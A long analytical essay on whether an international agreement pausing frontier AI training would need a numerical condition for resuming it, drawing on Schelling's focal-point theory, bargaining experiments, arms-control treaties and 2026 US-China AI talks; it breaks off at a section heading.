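# Numerical Thresholds as Focal Points in International AI Agreements

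## The problem of agreeing when AI training may resume

A numerical threshold in an international agreement is a quantity at which a duty, ban or permission begins or ends. States that distrust each other have often built agreements around such thresholds. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and in 1991 they capped each side's deployed warheads and the missiles and bombers that carry them. The economist Thomas Schelling gave an influential account of why bargainers so often settle on such figures. In his account, the figure serves as a focal point, an outcome that each party expects the others to expect because it stands out from the alternatives.

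The same idea applies to artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers want governments to agree to halt the most advanced AI development, and they define the limit as a number. A halt also needs conditions for ending it, but the proposals define these with words such as "consensus" and "strong". It is unclear whether two rival governments could accept a group of experts' decision that training may resume, or whether they would insist on a number for that too.

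### Training, compute and pauses

Current AI models consist largely of numbers called weights, and the biggest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. Training is the automated process that adjusts these weights until the model performs well. The model's behaviour emerges from this process rather than being written line by line, and developers find out afterwards what they have made. Frontier AI training means training the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

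A training run's size is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that its chips carry out. An H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, can perform up to 989 trillion of these a second in a common number format, or about 8.5 × 10^19 in a day at full speed. A run's total depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast they are, how long they run and how much of that time they spend on useful work.

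A compute cap is a limit on the FLOP that a developer may use to train one model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, made the fullest proposal for one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which drafts a treaty article by article. Their ceiling for a new training run is 10^24 FLOP, which would take a single H100 chip more than thirty years. They would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit compute as a proxy that inspectors can measure.

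A pause here means an agreed halt to frontier AI training above a stated limit. Under the draft treaty, people could still use existing models and developers could still train small ones. The resumption test is the condition that must hold before the parties lift or loosen the pause, and it can take two quite different forms.

In a numeric test, training may resume when a measured quantity reaches a value that the parties fixed in advance. An invented clause of this kind might run:

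> The Parties may resume training above the cap once three successive models trained below it have each obeyed at least 9,990 of the 10,000 shutdown orders in Annex B.

In an expert determination, training may resume when an appointed panel judges that it is safe enough. Again an invented clause:

> The Parties may resume training above the cap once a panel of twelve scientists, six named by each Party, finds that such training can proceed safely.

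Under the shutdown clause, the two governments do most of their arguing before they sign. They have to settle which orders go into the annex, how many a model may disobey and why three models are enough. After that, someone runs the tests and reads the result. Under the panel clause, they can sign much sooner because they need to agree only on who will decide. They postpone the substantive argument until the panel meets, and by then each government may have a good idea of whether it would gain or lose from a restart.

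The panel has its own advantage, because its twelve scientists would be free to notice dangers that nobody foresaw when drafting the annex, even in a model that obeyed every order in it. The two kinds of clause are also not fully distinct. The parties could put a number into the expert clause by requiring nine votes out of twelve, though that number would count opinions about safety rather than measure the models. The other clause requires judgment too, since somebody has to decide whether a model that shut down forty seconds late obeyed the order.

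### Proposed conditions for ending a pause

Scher and his co-authors want to prevent the premature creation of artificial superintelligence, by which they mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They worry mainly about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, which they think may take decades to solve. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk a lot but might also be too short, so they designed an agreement that could last as long as the danger does.

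On how it should end they are tentative. Scher and colleagues list four conditions that the parties might set for lifting the restrictions:

- a strong field of alignment research, with a record over several years of solving alignment problems
- an "established consensus" that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls against misuse and proliferation
- a globally monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution

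They add that world leaders may also want to see progress on unemployment, the concentration of power and geopolitical instability before training resumes.

Some parts of this list are easy to check, such as how many years a research field has existed and whether a global project has opened. The most important terms are harder to measure. Two governments could look at the same decade of alignment research and disagree about whether it amounts to a record of success. A "consensus" could mean every prominent researcher, nine in ten, or merely the absence of a respectable opposing camp, and the draft doesn't specify what share must agree. Whether one side has shown "due caution" will probably be judged by the other.

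The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 has a similar structure. Signed by tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and other people, it calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Polls could measure public buy-in as a percentage, and a survey of scientists could do much the same for consensus, but the statement gives no percentage for either. That is understandable in a short appeal for public support, but governments negotiating a treaty could hardly leave the percentages unspecified.

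By contrast, the limits that these conditions would lift are numerical. Besides the compute cap, the draft treaty limits chip clusters outside monitored facilities to the equivalent of 16 H100s, sets a 120-day deadline for declaring larger clusters, and allows 20 challenge inspections a year on any one party's territory. Scher and colleagues call many of these figures guesses that need further study, but argue that quantitative caps prevent disputes about what qualitative language means. If that is a good reason to set numerical limits during a pause, it seems an equally good reason to set numerical conditions for ending it.

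The lack of a numerical condition for resuming training may reflect the state of the science more than any oversight in the drafting. People already know how to count compute, but nobody yet has an accepted measure of whether a superintelligent system would be safe. Negotiators who wrote down a figure today would be guessing at the form of a solution that researchers have not found. The paper also states expressly that the exit conditions remain open to debate. Even so, the two governments would face this gap as soon as one of them wanted to resume training.

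The draft has a procedure for changing the numbers. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would oversee a technical body led by a Director-General. The Director-General could change a FLOP threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. The Council acts by consensus, and if it can't reach consensus, the existing rule stands. If raising the cap to end the pause followed the same procedure, either government could prolong the pause by withholding its consent. That would benefit a country that was behind and catching up by other means, and that motive would be hard to distinguish from honest doubt about safety.

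The draft already uses expert determination on a smaller scale. If monitoring of an approved training run reveals worrisome capabilities or behaviour, the technical body may halt that run, or a whole class of runs, until it judges that it is safe to proceed, with no numerical threshold for restarting. The draft therefore relies on the two powers accepting a technical body's opinion in day-to-day supervision, though each could veto that body's decisions. Governments may not accept the same arrangement for the cap itself, where far more is at stake.

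### Where diplomacy stands

No government has agreed to a compute cap or a pause on frontier AI training. The United States and China have agreed only to talk and to warn each other when something goes wrong.

The announcement followed a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two countries would set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a communication channel for incidents. The White House also said that both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) compares this with the Chinese State Council's version, which describes the same dialogue and channel but calls the subject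 AI throughout. The difference is harmless, but the two governments failed to use the same term even in a few sentences they had just negotiated.

The incident channel also needs a threshold, and Berkowitz noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would be serious enough to use it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought one likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a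 hospital. An agent that broke into a website without damaging anything would meet Triolo's description but not Chan's. In mid-November, a few days before the leaders met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

Expectations for the November round were modest but fairly specific. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, China, would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as hoping to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Shared testing methods would matter a great deal for any later test of whether training may resume, because two governments that test models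 differently will struggle to agree on a score.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the talks, summarised in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed, more specifically, that humans should always have a part in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contains this understanding. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had yet explained how it would work.

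Trump went further on 20 November, when he told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, though he had said in September that he was reluctant to add any. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be, how they would apply or when the two governments would negotiate them. When NBC asked what minimal safeguards would involve, he answered that the two leaders had not gone into definitions, according to a Romanian news report, *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. It is unclear whether officials also held the separate session of the dialogue that the September announcement had promised for November.

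Meanwhile, the rivalry continues. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the competition for AI supremacy would not affect the military understanding, but that American AI labs needed to keep their technological lead, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The two governments are still far from a pause. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and they suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency measures, which is roughly where the two governments are now.

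### The argument for a numeric test

Before agreeing to pause its most valuable research, a government would want to know what would allow that research to resume and whether its rival could delay this. If only a numerical threshold can answer these questions credibly, the conditions proposed so far are a serious obstacle to any pause.

Those who argue that the condition for resuming training must be a number have to show that numbers serve the purposes listed below and that a panel's verdict cannot serve them well enough.

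1. **Agreement needs a point on which expectations converge.** Two governments that could each live with many different terms will settle only on terms that each expects the other to accept and keep.
2. **Numbers supply such a point.** A round figure, an equal share or the existing level stands out from its neighbours in a way that a phrase like "safe enough" does not.
3. **Numbers make violations and disagreements easy to detect.** Once the parties have a stated quantity and a way to measure it, each can see whether the other has crossed the line, and both can see when they read the line differently.
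4. **Numbers resist accusations of bias.** A government that dislikes a measurement has to find fault with the measuring, whereas a government that dislikes a panel's verdict can blame the loyalties of the people on it.

The proposed conclusion is that rival states can accept only a numerical test for when AI training may resume, and would refuse to leave the decision to an expert panel.

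## Focal points: how expectations settle on one outcome

The argument for a numeric test starts from Thomas Schelling's ideas that bargainers need a point on which their expectations can converge, and that an outcome can provide one by standing out from the rest. Schelling (1960) developed both ideas in a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* on limited war, where he asked how two enemies who could hardly communicate might still keep a war within bounds. He first considered people who want the same thing but cannot talk, then people with opposed interests who cannot talk, and finally people with opposed interests who can.

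### Coordinating without talking

A man and his wife get separated in a department store without having agreed where to meet. Each wants to go wherever the other will go, so he can't just work out what she would do on her own. He has to guess what she will guess that he will guess, and so on without end. Schelling thought they would probably find each other anyway, because one meeting place may be so obvious that each can be sure the other finds it obvious too. The lost-and-found counter would work if the store has only one.

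Schelling tried puzzles like this on a few dozen people, in what he called an unscientific sample. When he asked where and when they would meet somebody in New York if the two could not communicate, more than half chose Grand Central Station and virtually all chose noon. He thought the choice of station might reflect where he ran the survey, in New Haven, Connecticut. When people had to call heads or tails and match a partner, 36 called heads and 6 called tails.

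Several of the puzzles used numbers. When respondents had to write the same positive number as everyone else, two-fifths of them wrote 1. In another puzzle, they would each receive whatever sum of money they named, as long as they all named the same sum. Twelve of 41 wrote $1,000,000, and all but three wrote a power of ten. The answers were more scattered when Schelling printed six numbers in a row and asked people to circle the same one. Slightly more people circled 7 than 100, and 13 came third.

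Schelling thought a focal point had to be unique as well as prominent, because people have no way to choose among equally prominent options. He drew a map with one house and many crossroads and asked people where they would go to find a partner. Eleven chose the house and would have met. The other four each chose a different crossroads.

### Opposed interests

Bargainers usually prefer different outcomes, so Schelling changed the heads-or-tails puzzle to make the prizes unequal. A match on heads pays $3 to A and $2 to B, a match on tails reverses the prizes, and a mismatch pays nothing. B would prefer that both choose tails, but if B expects A to choose heads, B does best by choosing heads too. Sixteen of the 22 people who played A chose heads, as did 15 of the 22 who played B.

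Schelling described this as substantially better than random play. The arithmetic is less impressive. If each A met a randomly chosen B, the chance that they would match is

(16/22 × 15/22) + (6/22 × 7/22) ≈ 0.58

compared with 0.50 if everyone had tossed a coin. The A players would earn $1.66 on average and the B players $1.25. Coin tossing would also have earned each side $1.25, so the A players took practically the whole gain from coordinating. Even so, the B players had good reason to go along. Against these opponents, heads earned a B player about $1.45 on average and tails about $0.82.

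People did much better when one option stood out more. In a three-player version, each player had one of the letters A, B and C, and all three had to write the letters in the same order. The player whose letter came first would get $3, the next $2 and the last $1. Nine of 12 A players wrote ABC, as did 10 of 12 B players and 14 of 16 C players, although that order gave the C players the smallest prize. At those rates, about 55 percent of randomly formed trios would agree on ABC, whereas three people choosing at random would agree on an order only one time in 36.

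The result most relevant to numbers came from a game in which two people divided $100. Each wrote down a claim without talking to the other. If the claims totaled $100 or less, each person got what they had claimed. Otherwise, both got nothing. Thirty-six of 40 people claimed exactly $50, and two of the others claimed $49 and $49.99.

Schelling called each player in such games "the prisoner or the beneficiary of their mutual expectations". A government in the C player's position would accept a term that favours its rival because it could see no other term on which the rival would join it. It would do so only if it preferred an unfavourable agreement to none.

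### Why talking leaves the problem in place

Schelling argued that governments negotiating a treaty still face a version of this guessing problem, even though they can talk and one can propose terms for the other to accept or refuse.

Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing $100 and will get only $20 each if they fail to agree. Any division that gives both of them more than $20 is better for them than no deal. If Ann is certain that Ben will hold out for $70, she should take $30, and so should Ben if he is certain that Ann will hold out for $70. The same reasoning supports an even split, or 51 to 49. Each of these divisions would hold if both people expected it, but they can't work out from the payoffs which one to expect.

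Each also knows that the other would give ground to save the deal. Ben can't defend a claim of $62 by saying he would walk away from $61, because Ann knows he wouldn't. He can stand firm only where he thinks she expects him to, and she is in the same position. In Schelling's account, the two settle on an outcome that differs in kind from the ones around it. The reason for choosing it may be weak, but a negotiator can at least defend it by asking where else they would settle.

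His example is a bargainer who has been demanding 60 percent. The bargainer can retreat to 50 and hold firm there, because the other side will recognise equal shares as a place to stop. But if the bargainer retreats to 49, the other side will expect a further slide to 48 and beyond. That expectation hurts the bargainer far more than the loss of one percentage point. Governments that make concessions on arms also worry that the other side will expect more.

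For situations in which people could talk, Schelling relied on everyday observation and reported no experiments. A car salesman whose lowest price works out at $2,507.63 is practically asking the customer to knock off the $7.63. Governments considered many formulas for funding UNRRA, the relief agency the Allies set up during the Second World War, and settled on 1 percent of each country's gross national product. A few years after the war, several oil-royalty agreements in the Middle East quickly converged on equal shares. These cases have other possible explanations. For example, Schelling pointed out that the United States preferred the 1 percent formula.

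He acknowledged that inferring from silent games how people behave when they can talk would be a guess, perhaps a wild one, and that a few tidy outcomes in real negotiations would not prove much. But he thought the two kinds of evidence supported each other, since the games showed that people can coordinate their expectations and the negotiations looked as though people were doing so. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) describes his further argument that talks with a fixed deadline end in a silent game, because at the last moment neither side has time to answer the other. That argument is weaker for diplomacy, where the parties can often agree to keep talking.

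### Which numbers stand out

Schelling's account creates a problem for anyone who uses it to defend numerical limits. He concluded that terms reached tacitly, or through partial and haphazard negotiation, must be "qualitatively distinguishable from the alternatives" and cannot simply be a matter of degree, but most numbers differ from their neighbours only in degree.

Schelling's main example is poison gas, which the opposing armies of the Second World War did not use against each other. Both sides could recognise "no gas" as a rule without discussing it, whereas "some gas" would have raised the questions of how much, where and under what circumstances. He listed other rules that might have been workable or even fairer, such as gas only against soldiers or only for defending forces, but neither side could have been confident that the other would pick the same one. Similarly, he argued that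 the countries fighting in the Korean War could observe a line between atomic weapons and all others far more easily than they could have agreed on a size limit for atomic weapons.

The rule "no gas" could be written as a limit of zero, but it requires no measurement. It works because it has no close substitutes. A test that required an AI model to obey 9,990 of 10,000 shutdown orders would therefore be a poor focal point. A government that wanted to resume training sooner could propose 9,980, and nothing about 9,990 would make it the obvious number to insist on. A rule that no model may ever disobey a shutdown order would stand out much more, though developers might never be able to meet it.

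Some numbers above zero do stand out, including an equal share (as in the $100 game), a power of ten, and often the existing level. Schelling gave one player a sheet of paper marked with an X and the other a blank sheet, and paid them only if exactly one sheet ended up with an X. Most players left the sheets as they were, which gave the original holder of the X the larger prize. A limit at current holdings might draw on the same tendency, although a country that was behind would have reason to object.

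A number can also stand out because somebody has already proposed it. In another of Schelling's games, two players had to pick the same letter out of five, and one of them proposed R before the referee cut off communication. Five of the eight people in the proposer's position chose R, as did eight of the nine people on the other side. The players didn't know each other's prizes, but they could settle on R because it was the only letter anyone had mentioned. The review by Isoni and colleagues describes a more formal experiment from 1993, by Russell Cooper and three co-authors. Two players preferred different outcomes, each worth 600 points to the player who preferred it and 200 to the other. They reached the first player's preferred outcome in 19 percent of cases when neither could communicate, and in 96 percent when the first player could send a non-binding message beforehand.

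This suggests that the first government to publish a figure for a treaty has an advantage. The advantage may not last long, because the other government can publish a competing figure the next day. Schelling noted that a lone proposal works only as long as no rival proposal creates ambiguity.

The information people have also affects which outcome they settle on. Schelling asked pairs to share a $25 tax, telling them that one had an income of $100 and the other $150. Most people in both roles chose to split it $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most people went back to sharing the tax equally. The incomes were the same but no longer stood out. A negotiator can use this by choosing which statistics a committee sees, or by adding so many others that the committee cannot settle on a formula the negotiator dislikes.

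These conditions are less strict for a treaty than for a silent truce. Schelling applied his rule about differences in kind to agreements that the parties reach with little communication. Negotiators with months to talk can explain an odd figure to each other and write it down, and once they sign, the agreement contains no competing figure. But focal points will give them less help in choosing an odd figure. A rule expressed in words is not always at a disadvantage either, since a complete ban can stand out more than a figure in the middle of a scale. Schelling thought that a mediator's proposal could also serve as a focal point.

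### Laboratory tests

Schelling said that some essential part of the study of games that mix shared and opposed interests is "necessarily empirical" (quoted in Field 2014, *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn’t Occur*). Economists have since run many of the experiments that he called for.

According to the review by Isoni and colleagues, systematic replication of Schelling's coordination results began with work that Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden published in 1994. The American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017) describes an experiment of this type from a study Sugden co-wrote. When asked to name any year, many people gave the year of their birth. When they would be paid for matching an anonymous partner's answer, most wrote 1990, the year of the experiment. The prospect of payment also shifted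 their choice of an English city from their home towns to London. They were looking for the answer that a stranger would also look for, and two governments that both wanted an agreement could presumably do the same.

Equal splits are harder to interpret. Most of Schelling's respondents claimed $50, perhaps because it stood out, but perhaps also because they thought it fair. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. A purely self-interested person would accept any positive amount, yet people often reject offers below 20 percent of the sum, and an even split is often the most common offer. Isoni and colleagues suggest possible reasons for this besides prominence, including guilt, a social norm of equal sharing and a dislike of unequal outcomes. So the popularity of equal splits does not show how often people would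 settle on a figure that was just as prominent but unfair.

Experimenters separate prominence from fairness by varying the names of the options, such as letters, since few people prefer one letter to another for its own sake. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) reports that prominent names lost much of their effect once the players' prizes differed even slightly. In one version, subjects imagined choosing which of two Chicago skyscrapers to go to. When both players would get the same prize, 90 percent of 60 people chose the Sears Tower.

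Their version with smaller prizes called the two options X and Y. When each player would receive $5 for matching on either option, 76 percent chose X, and randomly formed pairs would have matched 64 percent of the time. The researchers then changed the prizes so that one player would receive $5.10 for matching on X and the other would receive $5.10 for matching on Y, while the remaining prizes stayed at $5. The expected rate of matching fell to 38 percent, below the 50 percent that random choice would produce. It was 46 percent when the larger prize was $6 and 47 percent when it was $10. At $5.10, the players whom X favoured chose it less often than the others did, as if they were giving way. At $6 and $10, most players on both sides chose the option that paid them more, so they also tended to mismatch.

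In an experiment reported in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games* (Parravano and Poulsen, 2015), larger stakes improved coordination when both players received the same prize, but not when their prizes differed. The 288 participants, students in Norwich, England, each made a single choice between A and B. When matching paid both players £5, randomly formed pairs would have matched 71.6 percent of the time, and when it paid both £15, 95.8 percent. With unequal prizes of £5 and £6, the rate was 50.0 percent, and with prizes of £15 and £18, it was 49.7 percent.

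In the £15 and £18 game, a player who gave way would have lost £3, while a failure to match cost at least £15. Even so, half the pairs would have failed to match. The sums are tiny by a government's standards, and the students had no advisers and no second chance. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that governments will coordinate on a prominent but unfavourable number simply because the stakes are high.

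Unequal prizes hinder coordination more in some settings than in others. In 2013, Andrea Isoni and three co-authors showed pairs of players two discs on a grid, each worth a sum of money. In some games, each disc was nearer to a different player. Each player claimed one or more discs without knowing the other's claims, and if both claimed the same disc, neither received anything. The discs' positions had no effect on the rules, but they suggested that each player should take the nearer one. The table gives Isoni and colleagues' figures for the percentage of the available money that randomly formed pairs would have collected.

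| Values of the two discs | One disc nearer each player | No helpful layout |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4 | 46.7 |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8 | 48.6 |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4 | 45.7 |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9 | 35.0 |

Unlike the labels X and Y, the layout helped even when the discs differed in value. But its effect shrank as the values moved apart, and was not statistically significant when they were 10 and 1. Prominence seems to settle small conflicts well but large ones poorly. That is discouraging for a decision on whether to resume AI training, where a government might believe that it would lose a lead in the technology under the wrong threshold.

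Opposed interests and unequal outcomes usually occur together in such games. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *The pizza night game*, separated them with a game in which one player does better than the other wherever they meet. A wife who loves pizza and a husband who likes it less have to meet at one of two pizza restaurants. She will enjoy the evening more at either, but neither has any reason to prefer one to the other. Players agreed more often in this game than when each preferred a different outcome, even when its prizes were 17 and 4. By analogy, a weaker country might accept less than its rival if every workable agreement had that result. It would be more likely to resist if another plausible threshold would put it ahead.

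In experiments that the review describes, players who did not know who would gain from a particular division followed the layout less often than players who did know. Uncertainty about the payoffs seems to have been an obstacle in itself, so two governments may not agree more easily before either knows which threshold would favour it. A more encouraging result for governments, which also decide in groups, is that pairs of people deciding together chose the focal option more often than individuals did, especially when the payoff differences were small.

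Players in the games with labels and discs described so far could not communicate, whereas treaty negotiators bargain openly. In *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2014) let players bargain over the discs for 90 seconds while seeing each other's current claims. If both were still claiming the same disc at the end, both got nothing. Players rarely left any of the money undivided. Among the divisions that used all of it, they preferred the least unequal, even when the layout suggested another. The layout mattered mainly when some inequality was unavoidable, by influencing who got the larger share.

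In one game whose layout favoured the left-hand player, that player earned 10 percent more on average over 72 matches, according to the American Economic Association. In many pairs, both players claimed the most valuable disc until one backed down just before time ran out. So arbitrary prominence affects open bargaining, but less than Schelling had supposed, and after the parties have considered how much there is to share and how equally they can share it. This supports numerical limits that the parties can present as equal much more than limits that are merely round numbers.

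### Rival numbers and unknown thresholds

Even equality can point to more than one number. In a series of experiments, Alvin Roth and colleagues had two people divide 100 points, each worth a 1 percent chance of winning a prize, but the two prizes differed in value. If one player's prize is $20 and the other's is $5, they have equal chances of winning when each gets 50 points, but equal expected earnings of $4 when the player with the $20 prize gets 20 points and the other gets 80. Isoni and colleagues report in their review that agreements tended towards equal points when the player with the smaller prize did not know both values, and towards equal earnings when that player did. Two governments could likewise both argue for equality but measure it differently.

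A compromise between two focal numbers may match neither party's expectations. In a 1992 experiment, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden dealt two players four cards each. Between them the players held four aces, which were worth £10 if pooled, but both got nothing if their claims totaled more than £10. When one player held three aces and the other held one, they could split the money equally or in proportion to their aces, £7.50 to £2.50. Among players with three aces, 52 percent claimed £5, 24 percent claimed £6, and 12 percent claimed £7.50. Among players with one ace, 48 percent claimed £5, so a player who claimed £6 as a compromise would often have pushed the total above £10 and received nothing.

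People from different countries may have different focal points. Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing ran a game in 2014 with players from the United States and India, who could coordinate on an equal outcome or on one of two unequal ones. When the experimenters made one of the unequal outcomes stand out, the Indian players were more likely than the Americans to choose it. The Americans responded more strongly when the equal outcome stood out. Schelling had expected something like this, since he thought prominence depends on who the people are and what they know about each other.

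A numerical threshold can also fail because nobody knows where it lies. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this in experiments from 2012 onwards. Players contributed money, and all of them suffered a loss if the total fell below a threshold. Groups generally avoided the loss when they knew the threshold and failed to avoid it when they did not.

A calculation shows why uncertainty can have this effect. Suppose that each member of a group will lose $15 unless the group contributes $150, and that the others have promised enough for the group to reach $150 only if you contribute your full share. Holding back $1 would save you $1 but cost you $15, so you contribute in full. Now suppose that the threshold could lie anywhere between $100 and $200, with every value equally likely. Holding back $1 then raises the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which costs you 15 cents on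 average. You keep the dollar, and if everyone reasons as you do, the group contributes far too little.

Two governments could agree on an exact compute cap and an exact score for lifting it, and each would know what the other had promised. They would still not know how much computation makes training dangerous, or which score marks a safe model. Each could therefore believe that slightly exceeding the cap would add very little danger. Without knowing that a breach would cause disaster, they would need another reason to comply, such as the expectation that the other government would notice a breach and stop complying too.

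## Why arms control and environmental treaties use countable limits

Negotiators outside the laboratory also seem to prefer simple figures. In 1985 a group of European countries agreed to cut their sulphur dioxide emissions, the main cause of acid rain, by 30 percent. Schuessler and van der Rijt (2019), in *Focal Points in Negotiation*, observe that a figure like 28.765213 percent would have surprised most people far more, though it would presumably have worked about as well.

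Still, a round figure in a finished treaty is weak evidence for Schelling's account, because negotiators may settle the real dispute first and round the number afterwards. Better evidence comes from who proposed the figure, what the alternatives were and why the other side accepted it.

### Zero

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The upper limit has a geographic basis. Troitskiy (2019) notes in *Focal Points in Arms Control* that 5,500 kilometres is roughly the distance a missile must travel between Eurasia and North America.

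The Soviet Union began deploying intermediate-range nuclear missiles in Europe in the late 1970s, and NATO planned to deploy its own in response. Moscow offered to freeze its numbers if NATO dropped the plan, while NATO wanted to return to the situation before the Soviet deployments. In 1981 President Reagan proposed that neither side have any. Moscow refused, since the United States would have given up only missiles it had not yet deployed.

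The two sides then considered several figures above zero. In 1982 their chief negotiators worked out a compromise of 75 launchers each in Europe during a walk in the woods near Geneva, but both governments rejected it. At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev discussed keeping 100 warheads each, none of them in Europe. Gorbachev gave up the last 100 in 1987. The Soviet Union eventually destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

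Moscow rejected a limit of zero in 1981 and accepted it in 1987, although zero was equally prominent both times. In between, the Soviet Union had acquired a new leader, and NATO had deployed missiles in Western Europe that were a few minutes' flight from Soviet command centres. The prominence of zero can therefore help explain why the two sides chose that number, but not why they reached an agreement. Zero was also easier to verify than a limit of 100 warheads, because any missile of the banned type that an inspector found would be a violation. The limit lasted until 2019, when, according to HCSS (2024), the United States withdrew from the treaty after Russia had violated it.

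Troitskiy quotes the American arms control analyst Michael Krepon, who wrote that "the number that matters most in norm-setting is zero", but doubts that a limit of zero on all nuclear weapons would be stable. If every government had destroyed its arsenal, one that secretly built a few bombs would gain a decisive advantage, and others, fearing this, might build some first. A government with a thousand warheads has much less to fear from a rival that hides five.

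### Ratios, existing levels and parity

In November 1921 the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a naval conference in Washington by proposing that the leading naval powers stop building battleships, scrap many of the ones they had and fix the size of their fleets in proportion to existing strength. He calculated that this meant a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. Japan's navy wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage instead of 60, because its planners thought 70 percent would be enough to defeat an American fleet that had crossed the Pacific.

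Japan gave way in December. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, and Japan kept the new battleship *Mutsu*, which Hughes had wanted to scrap. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and other capital ships each, and Japan 315,000.

A ratio of small whole numbers was easy to remember, and Hughes could defend it by pointing to fleets that already existed. But 10:10:7 would have been almost as simple. Hughes also had an advantage unrelated to focal points, because American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams and knew that Tokyo had authorised its delegates to accept 60 percent if necessary.

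The treaty limited cruisers, smaller warships that scouted for the fleet and protected trade, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns each, but it did not limit how many each navy could have. Britain already had some cruisers of just under 10,000 tons and wanted to keep them, but most other cruisers of the time were much smaller. Within a few years all five signatories, which also included France and Italy, were building cruisers at or near 10,000 tons, because none wanted ships weaker than those its rivals were allowed to build. The limit coordinated the navies' expectations, but it led them to build larger ships.

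In 1972, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced a five-year agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers. *Strategic Offensive Arms Control in Russia-U.S. Relations* (Semenov, 2021) describes the ceiling as the number of land-based and submarine-based launchers on 1 July 1972. Either side could add submarine launchers only by replacing older ones. The freeze left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States with 1,054. The United States could accept this gap because it had more bombers and was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile.

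A freeze at existing levels meant the negotiators didn't have to decide how many missiles each country should have. But it limited launchers and did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. According to Semenov, the number of deployed warheads doubled in the United States and tripled in the Soviet Union during the 1970s as both countries put more on each missile.

The unequal launcher figures also met opposition in Washington, where Senator Henry Jackson persuaded Congress to ask that no future treaty hold the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union. At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed on an equal ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers. Up to 1,320 of these could be missiles with multiple warheads. The SALT II treaty of 1979 adopted the 2,400 ceiling and lowered it to 2,250 from 1981. At the signing, the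 Soviet Union declared 2,504 launchers and bombers and the United States 2,283, so the 2,400 ceiling lay between the two totals.

The status quo had worked as a focal point only while both sides were willing to accept an inequality. Once American senators insisted on parity, another freeze at existing levels was no longer the obvious outcome. Equality was also an incomplete answer, as Jonas Brown and William Zartman point out in their chapter of Schuessler and van der Rijt's volume, because the two governments readily accepted the principle but struggled to agree whether to apply it to the number of missiles, the types of missile or something else.

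### Halves, round numbers and earlier treaties

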